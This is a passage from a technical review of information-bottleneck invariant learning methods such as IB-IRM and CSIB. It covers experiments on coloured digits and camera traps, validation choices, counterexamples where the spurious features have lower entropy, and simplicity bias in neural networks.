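| AC-CMNIST | 30 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| Terra Incognita (one location) | 3 | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 2.0 |
| COCO (coloured backgrounds) | 4 | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

On CS-CMNIST, which is fully informative, the bottleneck adds about 11 percentage points of accuracy and the IRM penalty adds almost nothing, as predicted. The bottleneck makes the network rely less on colour, but accuracy is still 27 points below the oracle's 99.0%. Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on fully informative data, which is true of Example 2 but not of CS-CMNIST. If the random colours come from the full set of ten, only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training images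 show a digit in a colour other than its own.

In AC-CMNIST, the invariant features are partially informative about the label, and most of the gain over ERM comes from the IRM penalty. IRM and IB-IRM come within four points of the oracle's 70.4%. ERM relies on colour, which usually predicts the wrong label at test time.

With two classes, IB-ERM's 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, although it is well above ERM's 17%. The penalty made the network stop using colour but did not make it use the digit. The network may be predicting nearly the same class for every image, which would also fit the small variation between runs.

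### Camera traps and coloured backgrounds

For Terra Incognita, Ahuja and colleagues trained on three camera locations and tested on a fourth, L100. They used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million weights. IB-ERM beat ERM by 6.6 points, but this is weak evidence because there were only three runs and ERM's results varied widely.

*DGSAM* (2025) lists the same results for ERM and IRM at L100, but also a second ERM result of 54.3%, which would reduce IB-ERM's lead to about two points. The choice of location also matters, because with the first set of ERM results, IRM beats ERM at L100 and one other location but does worse at the remaining two.

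On COCO, which has ten object classes and entirely new background colours at test time, IB-ERM gained nine points over ERM, while IB-IRM gained only about two. Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the penalty weights for this dataset and suggest that better tuning would help IB-IRM put more weight on the bottleneck. That is plausible, but the same problem appeared in Example 2 with six environments, where they did tune the weights. When the invariant features are fully informative, the IRM penalty adds little and can apparently undo the bottleneck's benefit.

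### Choosing settings without the test data

The data used to choose a penalty weight can matter more than the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed collection of tests, compares three procedures: validating on held-out data from the training environments, leaving out one training environment at a time, and validating on data from the test environment. The third is useful for research but unavailable when preparing for an unseen environment. IRM's average accuracy over the collection is 66.0% with the first procedure and 62.9% with the second. The paper's main conclusion is that carefully tuned ERM does as well as competing methods.

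For AC-CMNIST, Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights on data from the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done before them. They acknowledge that this is not ideal. When they used data from the training environments instead, every method scored between 16% and 19%, about as badly as ERM:

| AC-CMNIST accuracy (%) | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated on the test environment | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
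| Validated on the training environments | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 |

In the training environments, the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, and the digit only 75%. A classifier that follows the colour therefore scores higher in validation on these data and is selected, even if one of the settings has produced a classifier that follows the digit. Using more validation data did not help.

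Validation on the test environment also helps to explain IB-ERM's 50% accuracy. A network that relies on colour scores less than 20% there, so validation ranks it below a network that has learned nothing and scores 50% by guessing.

CS-CMNIST does not have this problem. A classifier that follows the digit can be right on all the training data, while one that follows the colour is right on about 95.5%. Both ways of choosing the weights gave IB-ERM and IB-IRM about 72%. (Anyone checking these results in the appendix should go by the numbers. The AC-CMNIST table for validation on the test environment has a caption that says CS-CMNIST, and the paragraph about CS-CMNIST is headed AC-CMNIST.)

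The same difficulty arises outside images. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduces three artificial time-series datasets modeled on AC-CMNIST. In one, a low frequency in the signal agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% at test, while a high frequency agrees 75% of the time throughout. With validation on the training environments, all nine methods tested scored about 10% accuracy. With validation on the test environment, IRM averaged 54.1%, IB-ERM 26.8% and ERM 23.7%. These are two-class tasks, so even IRM's average is only slightly above guessing.

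Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, found a milder version of the problem in ordinary sensor data, which was not designed to mislead. They ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors, and measured how much accuracy they could have gained by using test data to choose which saved version of a model to keep. For models that combined several kinds of improvement, validation on the training environments recovered 53% of that gain when the test data came from a new dataset, but only 26% when the phone was in a new position on the body.

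### Results outside the original paper

The most favourable later results for the bottleneck are also from *WOODS*, which shares several authors with the IB-IRM paper and so is not a fully independent test. On five real classification datasets, IB-ERM had the highest average of the nine methods. Its largest gain over ERM was in recognizing Argentinian Sign Language from people absent from the training videos (57.3% against 53.4%). It did slightly worse than ERM at recognizing activities from new phones and watches. *WOODS* did not test IB-IRM.

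Independent tests are less encouraging. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) compared IB-IRM with ERM on five DomainBed datasets. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) tested how well IB-ERM tells dividing cells from lookalikes in tissue images. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2024) included IB-IRM in a comparison on synthetic graphs. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on clean and slightly noisy digits and tested them on much noisier ones.

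| Test (accuracy, %) | ERM | IRM | With a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WOODS*, five real datasets | 66.4 | 62.6 | 67.6 (IB-ERM) |
| Five DomainBed datasets | 63.3 | 61.6 | 62.6 (IB-IRM) |
| Dividing cells | 79.1 | 78.1 | 74.9 (IB-ERM) |
| Synthetic graphs | 50.0 | 56.8 | 57.2 (IB-IRM) |
| Very noisy digits, small network | 26.5 | 38.0 | 54.6 (IB-IRM) |
| Very noisy digits, ResNet-50 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 30.1 (IB-IRM) |

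On the DomainBed datasets, IB-IRM did better than IRM on average but slightly worse than ERM. Across all four Terra Incognita locations it scored 43.4%, against 46.1% for ERM, so the gain at L100 did not carry over to the whole dataset. Its one large advantage was on Office-Home, a dataset of household objects, where it scored 70.9% against ERM's 66.5%. The 70.9% may be a copying error, since it is the same as the paper's result for IB-IRM combined with SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and raised most methods to about 70% on this dataset. ERM's listed score of 73.5% on the VLCS dataset is probably a misprint, since the paper's stated ERM average of 63.3% requires 77.5%. The differences between methods are small enough that such errors can change which one ranks first.

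The weight on the bottleneck penalty affected accuracy much more than the choice between ERM and IB-IRM. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* reports an average accuracy of 88.1% with a weight of 1, 86.5% with 10 and 75.8% with 100. The paper gives 100 as the default for IB-IRM, so someone who used the default without tuning it could underestimate the method.

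IB-IRM did better than ERM in the graph experiments, but most of the gain seems to come from the IRM part. The paper lists IRM's average as 46.8, but the six results in its row average 56.8. The standard deviations are mostly above 10 points, so the 0.4-point difference between IRM and IB-IRM means little. On the partially informative graphs of Yao and colleagues, IB-IRM scored 73.9%, 50.9% and 42.1%, slightly below ERM each time.

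A bottleneck might also improve calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma found that IB-IRM gives consistent calibration across environments. A method could improve calibration without making fewer errors, so this finding is compatible with the weak accuracy results.

Napoli and Borin's study is the broadest recent one, though it tested neither IRM nor the bottleneck methods. None of its twelve alternatives to ERM, including V-REx, significantly improved average accuracy when used alone. Changing the network helped more. A layer that adapts its filters to each input raised average accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points, and combining that layer with an improved version of ERM raised it by 2.9. If the bottleneck methods behave like the methods in this study, their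 benefit should depend heavily on the network.

### The choice of network

On noisy digits, IB-IRM beat ERM by 28 points at the highest noise level in the table with a small convolutional network of about 370,000 weights, but lost by 25 points with ResNet-50. Li, Hong and colleagues chose the models that did best at a lower noise level, also absent from training, and averaged the top three of 20, so every method had some help from test-like data. The noise also gradually destroys the useful features, unlike a spurious colour or background. Even so, a result from a small network is evidently a poor guide to how a larger one will perform.

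The original experiments used small networks for the coloured digits and ResNet-50, now an old architecture, for Terra Incognita, which limits what one can conclude from them. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ERM with ResNet-50 scored 85.5% on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for ERM with a linear classifier on features from a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. It reports 96.1% and 95.4% with large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. These improvements are far larger than any difference between ERM and IB-IRM on PACS.

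High scores on PACS do not mean that large pretrained models have solved the problem of spurious features, because their training data probably include many cartoons and sketches, and the test styles may not be new to them. Li, Hong and colleagues found that CLIP models can adapt almost perfectly to a new task and still be extremely sensitive to a mild shift of a kind rare in pretraining. In some cases they lost more accuracy than models trained from scratch.

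None of these studies tested IB-ERM or IB-IRM on features from such models, so their results don't show whether a bottleneck would still help there. A linear classifier on fixed features is closer to the theory than a network trained end to end. It would also take little compute to train with many penalty weights, but choosing among them would still require suitable validation data.

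## When the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one

Even with a linear model and exact minimization, an entropy constraint can select the wrong feature. The IB-IRM guarantee for fully informative features assumes that the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the invariant one, so using the spurious feature adds entropy. Deng and Jia showed that IB-IRM can fail when this relation is reversed and the invariant feature varies more than the spurious one.

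Later work does not always mention the assumption. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), for example, explains its results by the general principle that low entropy encourages a representation to keep invariant features and discard spurious ones, and cites Ahuja and colleagues for the proof.

### Reversing the relation

The original assumption and its reverse are

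$$Z^e_{spu} \leftarrow A Z^e_{inv} + W^e \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z^e_{inv} \leftarrow A Z^e_{spu} + W^e,$$

where $W^e$ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of the feature on the right-hand side. In the reversed version, the type of landscape could determine roughly which animals live there, while the animals vary a good deal in shape. Substituting this relation into a linear score gives

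$$\Phi_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \Phi_{spu} \cdot Z^e_{spu} = (\Phi_{spu} + \Phi_{inv} A) \cdot Z^e_{spu} + \Phi_{inv} \cdot W^e.$$

The original proof lowered the entropy by dropping the noise term, which left a score based only on the invariant features. Dropping it here lowers the entropy for the same reason, but the remaining score depends only on the spurious features.

If each value of $Z_{spu}$ occurs with only one true label (the label before any random flips), the averaging argument from the original proof applies, so the training error stays the same. The lowest-entropy predictor then ignores the animal and uses the landscape.

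### Two counterexamples

Deng and Jia's first counterexample has one invariant feature and one spurious feature, with $Z_{inv} = Z_{spu} + W$. The true label is 1 if $Z_{inv}$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

| Environment | $Z_{spu}$ | $Z_{inv}$ | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Second training | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

Both features classify the training data perfectly, apart from any label noise. Within each training environment, $Z_{spu}$ is constant, so its entropy is zero, while $Z_{inv}$ takes two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. IB-IRM therefore selects $Z_{spu}$. At test time the resulting classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong half the time. The invariant rule would have worked, because −1 and 3 both occur in training.

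A training environment with only one label is unusual, but $Z_{spu}$ still has lower entropy than $Z_{inv}$ when the environments are pooled (1 bit versus 2 bits).

In the second counterexample, both labels occur in every environment. The invariant feature is −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the label depends on its sign. The spurious feature is 1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0 in the first training environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the second. At test time, its signs flip.

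The invariant feature has an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, and the spurious feature has an entropy of 1 bit, the minimum for any score that separates two equally common labels. Any error-free linear score with nonzero weight on $Z_{inv}$ takes six values in each environment, so its entropy is 2.58 bits. IB-IRM therefore selects the spurious feature and gets every test example wrong.

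Without label noise, the invariant features in both examples are fully informative, which is the case where compression was supposed to help. The invariance constraint does not help either, even with cross-entropy loss, because no value of $Z_{spu}$ occurs in both training environments, so its label frequencies cannot conflict between them. The constraint could exclude the noisy copy of the label in the earlier example because the copy's error rate varied between environments.

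The result also depends on the representation being linear. A nonlinear representation could output only the sign of $Z_{inv}$, which has the same entropy as the spurious feature in both examples.

### The general condition

Deng and Jia generalize the examples in a theorem. Suppose that the invariant features are bounded, strictly separable and satisfy support overlap. Then IB-IRM, IB-ERM, IRM and ERM all fail, whatever the risk threshold, under two conditions:

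- A linear boundary separates the spurious features that occur with label 1 from those that occur with label 0, across all the training environments.
- In each training environment, $H(Z_{inv}) > H(Z_{spu})$.

The first condition means that a classifier can avoid all training errors using only the spurious features. Such a classifier is optimal in every training environment, so it also satisfies the invariance constraint. This is enough for ERM and IRM to fail in the same sense as before. The second condition is meant to ensure that compression favours the classifier that uses only spurious features.

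The second condition is not quite right, because it compares the entropy of all the features of each kind, while IB-IRM compares the entropy of what the model learns from them. Suppose that one invariant feature is −1 or 1 and determines the label, and that a second takes eight equally likely values and doesn't affect the label. Together they have 4 bits of entropy. The spurious feature is 1 or 2 for one label and −1 or −2 for the other, with all four values equally likely, so it has 2 bits. Both conditions of the theorem hold, but a score based on the first invariant feature has only 1 bit, so IB-IRM with a risk threshold of zero selects that score and generalizes. The condition should instead compare the lowest entropy that each kind of feature allows without losing accuracy. This doesn't affect the two counterexamples, because they have only one feature of each kind.

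Other bottleneck methods depend on a similar ordering, which is an explicit assumption in CE-IRM and CIGA. IIB (Li et al.) searches for the feature with the least information among those that satisfy the invariance constraint, so it could also select the spurious feature in the second counterexample.

### When spurious features separate the labels

Deng and Jia argue that spurious features commonly separate the labels perfectly when there are many spurious dimensions and few environments. Suppose that in each environment all the cows have one background and all the camels have another. With $n$ environments there are at most $2n$ backgrounds, each a point in $o$-dimensional space. They conclude that a linear classifier can probably separate these points by label if $n < o/2$.

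In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on $o$ random points in $o$ dimensions with random labels, for values of $o$ between 100 and 10,000. It reached zero training error in all 100 runs at every size. The classifier has one weight per dimension, so requiring a score of 1 or −1 at each point gives $o$ equations in $o$ unknowns. These have a solution whenever the points are linearly independent, which random points almost always are.

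The argument is less convincing for real photographs, where the background varies from picture to picture, so the number of points grows with the number of photographs. A single cow on sand can also rule out separation if the same sand appears behind a camel. In AC-CMNIST, the colour disagrees with the label in 10% or 20% of the training images, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem is more relevant to data in which the environment leaves a nearly constant trace, such as scans from hospitals that each use a different scanner for each group of patients.

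### Asking a labeller about altered inputs

When both features fit the training data, something other than those data has to show which one determines the label. Deng and Jia's method, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), uses a labeller, usually a person, who judges altered inputs. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear model with IB-ERM. Because of the bottleneck, the model probably uses only part of the input.
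2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the representation matrix $\Phi$. This divides the input space into directions that affect the model's output and directions that don't.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. In one, set all the used directions to a very large negative value $-M$, and in the other set them to $+M$. Keep the unused directions as they were.
4. Ask the labeller for the true label of each copy.
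5. If the labels differ, keep the model, since the part of the input that it uses affects the label. If they are the same, discard that part of the input and return to step 1 with the rest.

In the second counterexample, the first round of training selects $Z_{spu}$. For an example with $Z_{inv} = 3$ and $Z_{spu} = 1$, setting $Z_{spu}$ to −100 and then to 100 gives two inputs that both have label 1, because $Z_{inv}$ is still 3. CSIB therefore discards $Z_{spu}$. In the next round, only $Z_{inv}$ is left. Setting it to −100 and then to 100 gives labels 0 and 1, so CSIB keeps the model from this round.

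CSIB doesn't use the invariance constraint, so it can work with a single training environment. Deng and Jia prove that it succeeds when the spurious feature is a noisy version of the invariant one, when the invariant feature is a noisy version of the spurious one, and when the spurious feature depends on the label. In the second case, the spurious features must also separate the labels. The theorem assumes their weaker condition on classifiers instead of support overlap.

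The proof shows that IB-ERM never mixes the two kinds of feature, so each round extracts only invariant or only spurious ones. Each round that finds spurious features removes at least one dimension of them, so the process must end. When the spurious feature follows the label, however, the proof assumes that the spurious values for each label vary and have a mean of zero. The second counterexample does not satisfy this assumption, although direct calculation shows that CSIB works there.

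The proof also assumes that the input is a rotation or reflection of the underlying features, whereas the general model allows any invertible mixture. This matters in the earlier mixing example, with $X_1 = Z_{inv} + \tfrac12 Z_{spu}$ and $X_2 = \tfrac{1}{10} Z_{spu}$. If the model has learned the spurious feature, which depends only on $X_2$, CSIB changes $X_2$ and holds $X_1$ fixed. For an example with both features equal to 1, the altered inputs are $(1.5, -100)$ and $(1.5, 100)$, which correspond to $Z_{inv} = 501.5$ and $Z_{inv} = -498.5$. Changing $X_2$ has therefore changed the invariant feature (the animal) as well as the spurious one (the background). The true labels of the two inputs differ, so CSIB keeps a model that uses only the spurious feature.

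The main practical difficulty is making altered inputs that a person can label. Setting a direction in pixel space to an extreme value would rarely produce a picture of a cow or a camel. Each round needs only two labels, but there may be up to one more round than there are spurious dimensions. Deng and Jia list the extra supervision and the restriction to linear models as limitations. To avoid working with raw pixels, they suggest first learning a representation in which the underlying features are mixed only linearly. The labeller would still need to see what a change in that representation looks like.

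### Deng and Jia's experiments

Deng and Jia tested the methods on three linear problems, each with five invariant and five spurious features. They call these Examples 1 to 3, but the problems differ from those of Aubin and colleagues. Example 1 is a version of the cow-and-camel problem in which the background always matches the animal in training. In Example 2, the invariant features equal the spurious ones plus noise. In Example 3, the spurious features follow the label. The table gives the classification error with three training environments.

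| Problem | Features with lower entropy | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Invariant | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Example 2 | Spurious | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | Spurious | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Example 3 gives the clearest evidence that compression can increase error. Its invariant features have a much larger margin than its spurious ones, so ERM mostly learns the invariant features and has an error of 0.18. Adding the bottleneck raises the error to 0.50. IB-ERM's error on Examples 2 and 3 is also 0.50 with one and with six environments.

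Example 1 is weaker evidence that the bottleneck works when the invariant features have lower entropy than the spurious ones. Its animal and background features have the same distribution, except that the background features are 100 times as large. Each animal feature therefore has about 6.6 bits less differential entropy than a background feature, but this difference depends only on the units, so rescaling the animal features would remove or reverse it.

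The background in Example 1 also separates the labels perfectly, and the results change when it doesn't. With the match rates that Aubin and colleagues used, IB-ERM again had no errors. ERM had an error of 0.45 with one linear layer but no errors with two, although both models can represent the same classifiers. Deng and Jia don't explain this difference. One possible reason is that the two-layer model multiplies the weights of its layers together, so it can take fewer steps to reach the large weights that the small animal features require.

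The results for IRM depend heavily on tuning. Deng and Jia chose the settings using 20 test examples and tried only three settings per method for the main results. When they tried ten, IRM's error on Example 2 fell from 0.50 to zero, while IB-ERM's stayed at 0.50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because IRM's solutions include good classifiers as well as bad ones. But IRM also reached zero error with a single training environment, so its success cannot be due to invariance between environments. With ten settings, CSIB's error was at most 0.02 on Examples 2 and 3.

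Another test used coloured digits, with the same label noise and colour rates as AC-CMNIST. ERM and IB-ERM both reached 9.9% accuracy, which is what a classifier would score by following the colour. IRM scored 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%. Only CSIB did better than guessing, but it was well below the 75% that a classifier would score by reading every digit correctly.

The figures for IRM and IB-IRM are very different from those in the original paper:

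| AC-CMNIST accuracy (%) | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, validated on the test environment | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, validated on the training environments | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Deng and Jia | 20.4 | 43.8 |

The most likely reason is tuning. Ahuja and colleagues tried 25 settings per method and validated on 2,500 images, while Deng and Jia chose among only three settings using 20 test images. Twenty images would be enough to distinguish a classifier that follows the digit from one that follows the colour, since the first would get about 13 right and the second about 2, but possibly none of the three settings produced a digit classifier. The standard deviation of IB-IRM's accuracy was 12.5 points, which suggests that some runs found a good setting. Deng and Jia also had only 10,000 images in each training environment, compared with 25,000 in the original experiment.

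CSIB's lead over IRM on this dataset is weak evidence that CSIB is the better method. A well-tuned IRM scored seven points higher in the original experiment, without a labeller.

### Trained networks also favour simple features

Ordinary training can favour simple features even without an entropy constraint, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form, in which fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks relied only on the simplest of several features that each predicted the label perfectly. These early demonstrations used partly artificial images, in which features are easy to define. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

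A network can even favour a feature that predicts the label less well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large. Nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more still. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it. On images, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the colour of a large circle and too little on that of a smaller square, even when the square predicted the label better. Backgrounds may have a similar advantage over animals because they usually fill more of the picture.

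Low entropy and simplicity are different properties. Scaling up a discrete feature's values makes it easier to learn but leaves its Shannon entropy unchanged. The colour and the digit's class in AC-CMNIST each have 1 bit of entropy, but recognizing the digit takes a much more complicated function than recognizing the colour. An exact entropy constraint does not account for that function's complexity. If a nonlinear encoder can reduce both features to 1 bit, simplicity bias is likely to determine which one the model uses, and that would usually be the colour.

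Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, relate the complexity of the function to the amount of training data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. For a model $p$ and $N$ training examples, the total length is

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(Y \mid X)].$$

The first term is the cost of describing the model, and the second is the cost of describing the labels with its help. A complex model is worth its extra cost only if there are enough examples to recover it through better predictions. The switch from a spurious model to a robust one should therefore occur at

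$$N = \frac{L(p_{robust}) - L(p_{spur})}{\text{loss}(p_{spur}) - \text{loss}(p_{robust})},$$

where the losses are averages per example. Suppose that a digit classifier costs 2,000 bits more than a colour classifier and makes no errors. If the colour matches the label 90% of the time, the colour classifier loses 0.47 bits per example, and the switch comes at about 4,300 examples. At 99% it comes at about 25,000. If the colour matches the label every time, the denominator is zero and the switch never comes. This is the case in Deng and Jia's theorem, where no amount of data from the same environments favours the invariant feature.

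Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. They estimated a model's description length from how much data a network needed to learn the feature. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

They also found a case in which simplicity helps. Each image had a watermark, one of a set of random patterns that differed between environments. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but using them required memorizing every pattern. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more, though larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch. Limiting the training data can therefore protect a robust feature if the spurious alternative is more complex.

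In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training for data with an "exclusive or" pattern. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new environments, and their image experiments support this.

Networks do not always ignore the more complex feature. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), simple features predicted the label only for some groups of examples, and the complex features kept their predictive power. The paper also cites earlier work in which networks trained on spurious correlations still learned the core features, and retraining only the last layer on data from the target environment could recover them. Retraining works only if the layer before the last still contains those features, and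 Ahuja and colleagues applied the variance penalty to that layer for their coloured digits.

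## When compression discards useful signal

An entropy constraint that selects an invariant feature can still discard other information the model will need later. It may drop a second invariant feature that looks redundant, a stable feature that predicts the label only modestly, or information that isn't needed to predict the training labels.

### Redundant invariant features

Suppose an animal's shape and coat texture each determine its label. Three independent fair bits set the label and features. The first determines whether the label $y$ is −1 or 1, the second whether the shape feature $s$ is $y$ or $3y$, and the third whether the texture feature $t$ is $y$ or $3y$. A feature hidden in a test photograph has value 0. All three scores in the table classify the training data correctly, with an average margin of 2.

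| Score | Entropy | Variance | Error without shape | Error without texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 2 bits | 5 | 50% | 0% |
| $t$ | 2 bits | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| $(s+t)/2$ | 2.5 bits | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Every error-free linear score has at least 2 bits of entropy, and every score that uses both features has more than 2. A classifier trained under an exact entropy constraint therefore uses only one feature, and it fails when tall grass or bad light hides that feature. This is consistent with the theorem about IB-IRM, which assumes support overlap for the invariant features. A hidden shape violates that assumption because it is a value that never occurs in training.

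The variance penalty does better here because averaging two varying measurements reduces the spread. For a linear model with logistic loss, the IB-ERM objective is strictly convex and symmetric in shape and texture, so its only minimum gives them equal weight. A neural network may still give more weight to one of them because of simplicity bias.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, give the example of a classifier that recognizes birds by their feet and fails when the feet are under water. They point out that any subset of the invariant features satisfies the invariance condition, so the condition cannot tell a model to learn the beak and tail as well. They propose looking for a classifier $w$ that does well on every subset:

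$$\min_w \; \max_{e} \; \max_{\hat Z \subseteq Z_{inv}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(\hat Z), Y^e)\big].$$

Solving this directly would take images with each feature removed in turn. Their method, ASGDRO, instead minimizes

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \leq \rho} R^e(\theta + \epsilon),$$

which favours parameters $\theta$ whose neighbours also have a low risk in every environment. In a linear model with equally useful features, this approximately minimizes the length of the vector of mixing weights. Relying on one of two features gives a length of 1, and dividing the weight equally gives 0.71. The proof covers only a very simple case, with squared error and every feature fixed at 1.

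Kim and colleagues made two-class digit images in which both colour and shape are invariant and the position of a box is spurious. The box position matches the class 95% of the time in training, and this relationship is reversed at test time. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Group DRO, an existing method, minimizes the loss on the worst group of examples.

| Features in the test images | ERM | Group DRO | ASGDRO |
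|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Shape only | 57.4 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Shape and misleading box | 34.6 | 57.5 | 66.6 |

All three methods learned the colour and very little about the shape. ASGDRO did best without colour, but its score of 69% is still low for a task where guessing scores 50%, and its results varied by about six points between runs.

Kim and colleagues did not run IB-IRM on these images, but they list its results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Its accuracy on the worst group was 76.5%, compared with 75.6% for IRM, 90.6% for group DRO and 91.4% for ASGDRO. Most of ASGDRO's lead over IB-IRM therefore seems to come from training on the worst group, and little from using more invariant features.

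In *IMC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built six image and text datasets in which several causes determine each label. They found that existing invariant-learning algorithms rely disproportionately on some of the causes.

### Keeping more than the training task needs

The same problem arises without an explicit bottleneck. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that ordinary training has no reason to accumulate features that do not improve training performance. They measure what a representation offers by $C^*_P(\Phi)$, the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach with it on data from distribution $P$. If $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are both optimal for the training distribution, then

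$$C^*_P(\Phi_1) \leq C^*_P(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) \leq C^*_P(\Phi_1).$$

The first inequality holds because no representation beats an optimal one, and the second holds because extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. Combining the two representations therefore doesn't help on the training distribution, but it may help a lot on a different distribution $Q$, as combining shape and texture does when one of them disappears.

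Zhang and Bottou trained ten copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and joined their features. A linear classifier on the joined features reached 49.7% accuracy on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, compared with 37.9% for a single network. A single wider network, with 375 million weights compared with 235 million for the ten copies, had about the same accuracy on ImageNet but reached only 38.7% on iNaturalist. Training the copies separately also helped, as four trained this way reached 46.6%, compared with 41.9% for four trained jointly as one network.

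Another of their experiments suggests that networks find useful features and then lose them. They joined five snapshots from a single training run that used large steps, and the combination did about as well as five separately trained networks on tasks with few examples.

Richer features also helped when the environment changed. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from training. With settings chosen on the training hospitals, ERM scored 66.6% and V-REx 69.6% when they started from an ordinary network. When they started from 20 joined networks, they scored 76.5% and 76.4%, and the standard deviation fell from about 10 points to 0.5. With the richer features, V-REx's invariance penalty gave no advantage over ERM.

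Kim and colleagues list similar results for FeAT, a method that learns richer features before invariant training. On Camelyon17, IRM scored 64.2% alone, 75.7% after ordinary pretraining and 78.0% after FeAT. Ordinary pretraining was thus enough to produce most of the improvement.

### Weak but stable features

A stable feature may seem too weakly predictive of the label to justify the entropy it adds. Suppose the images in AC-CMNIST had a second invariant feature, the slant of the digit, which matched the label 60% of the time and was independent of the digit given the label. The invariance constraint excludes colour, which leaves the options below. Loss and entropy are in bits, and $\nu$ is the weight on entropy when entropy is added to the loss as a penalty.

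| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest loss | Selected if $r^{th}$ is | Selected if $\nu$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and slant | 1.99 | 0.789 | 0.789 to 0.811 | below 0.022 |
| Digit only | 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 to 1 | 0.022 to 0.19 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 or more | above 0.19 |

(Above $r^{th} = 0.971$, slant alone also qualifies and ties with the digit.) The general rule for the penalized version is that a feature $F$ is worth adding to the features $G$ only if

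$$I(Y; F \mid G) > \nu\, H(F \mid G).$$

So $\nu$ is the number of bits of information about the label that a feature must supply for each bit of entropy it adds.

The rule can also reject features that are weak individually but useful together. Suppose fifteen features each match the label 60% of the time, independently given the label. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, but with $\nu = 0.05$, the entropy penalty on any selection of these features exceeds the information it carries about the label. The vote has only 1 bit of entropy and carries about 0.25 bits of information about the label, so a model that can compute the vote before the penalty applies would keep it.

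In linear regression with squared error and centred data, adding the variance penalty $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ divides every weight by $1+\gamma$, so both weak and spurious features keep their relative importance.

A hidden layer can behave more abruptly if the last layer also has a weight penalty $\mu$. Consider one feature with variance 1 and a least-squares coefficient of $b > 0$. When the network chooses the cheapest scale for its hidden layer, the two penalties together cost $2\sqrt{\gamma\mu}\,|a|$, where $a$ is the network's overall coefficient. Minimizing

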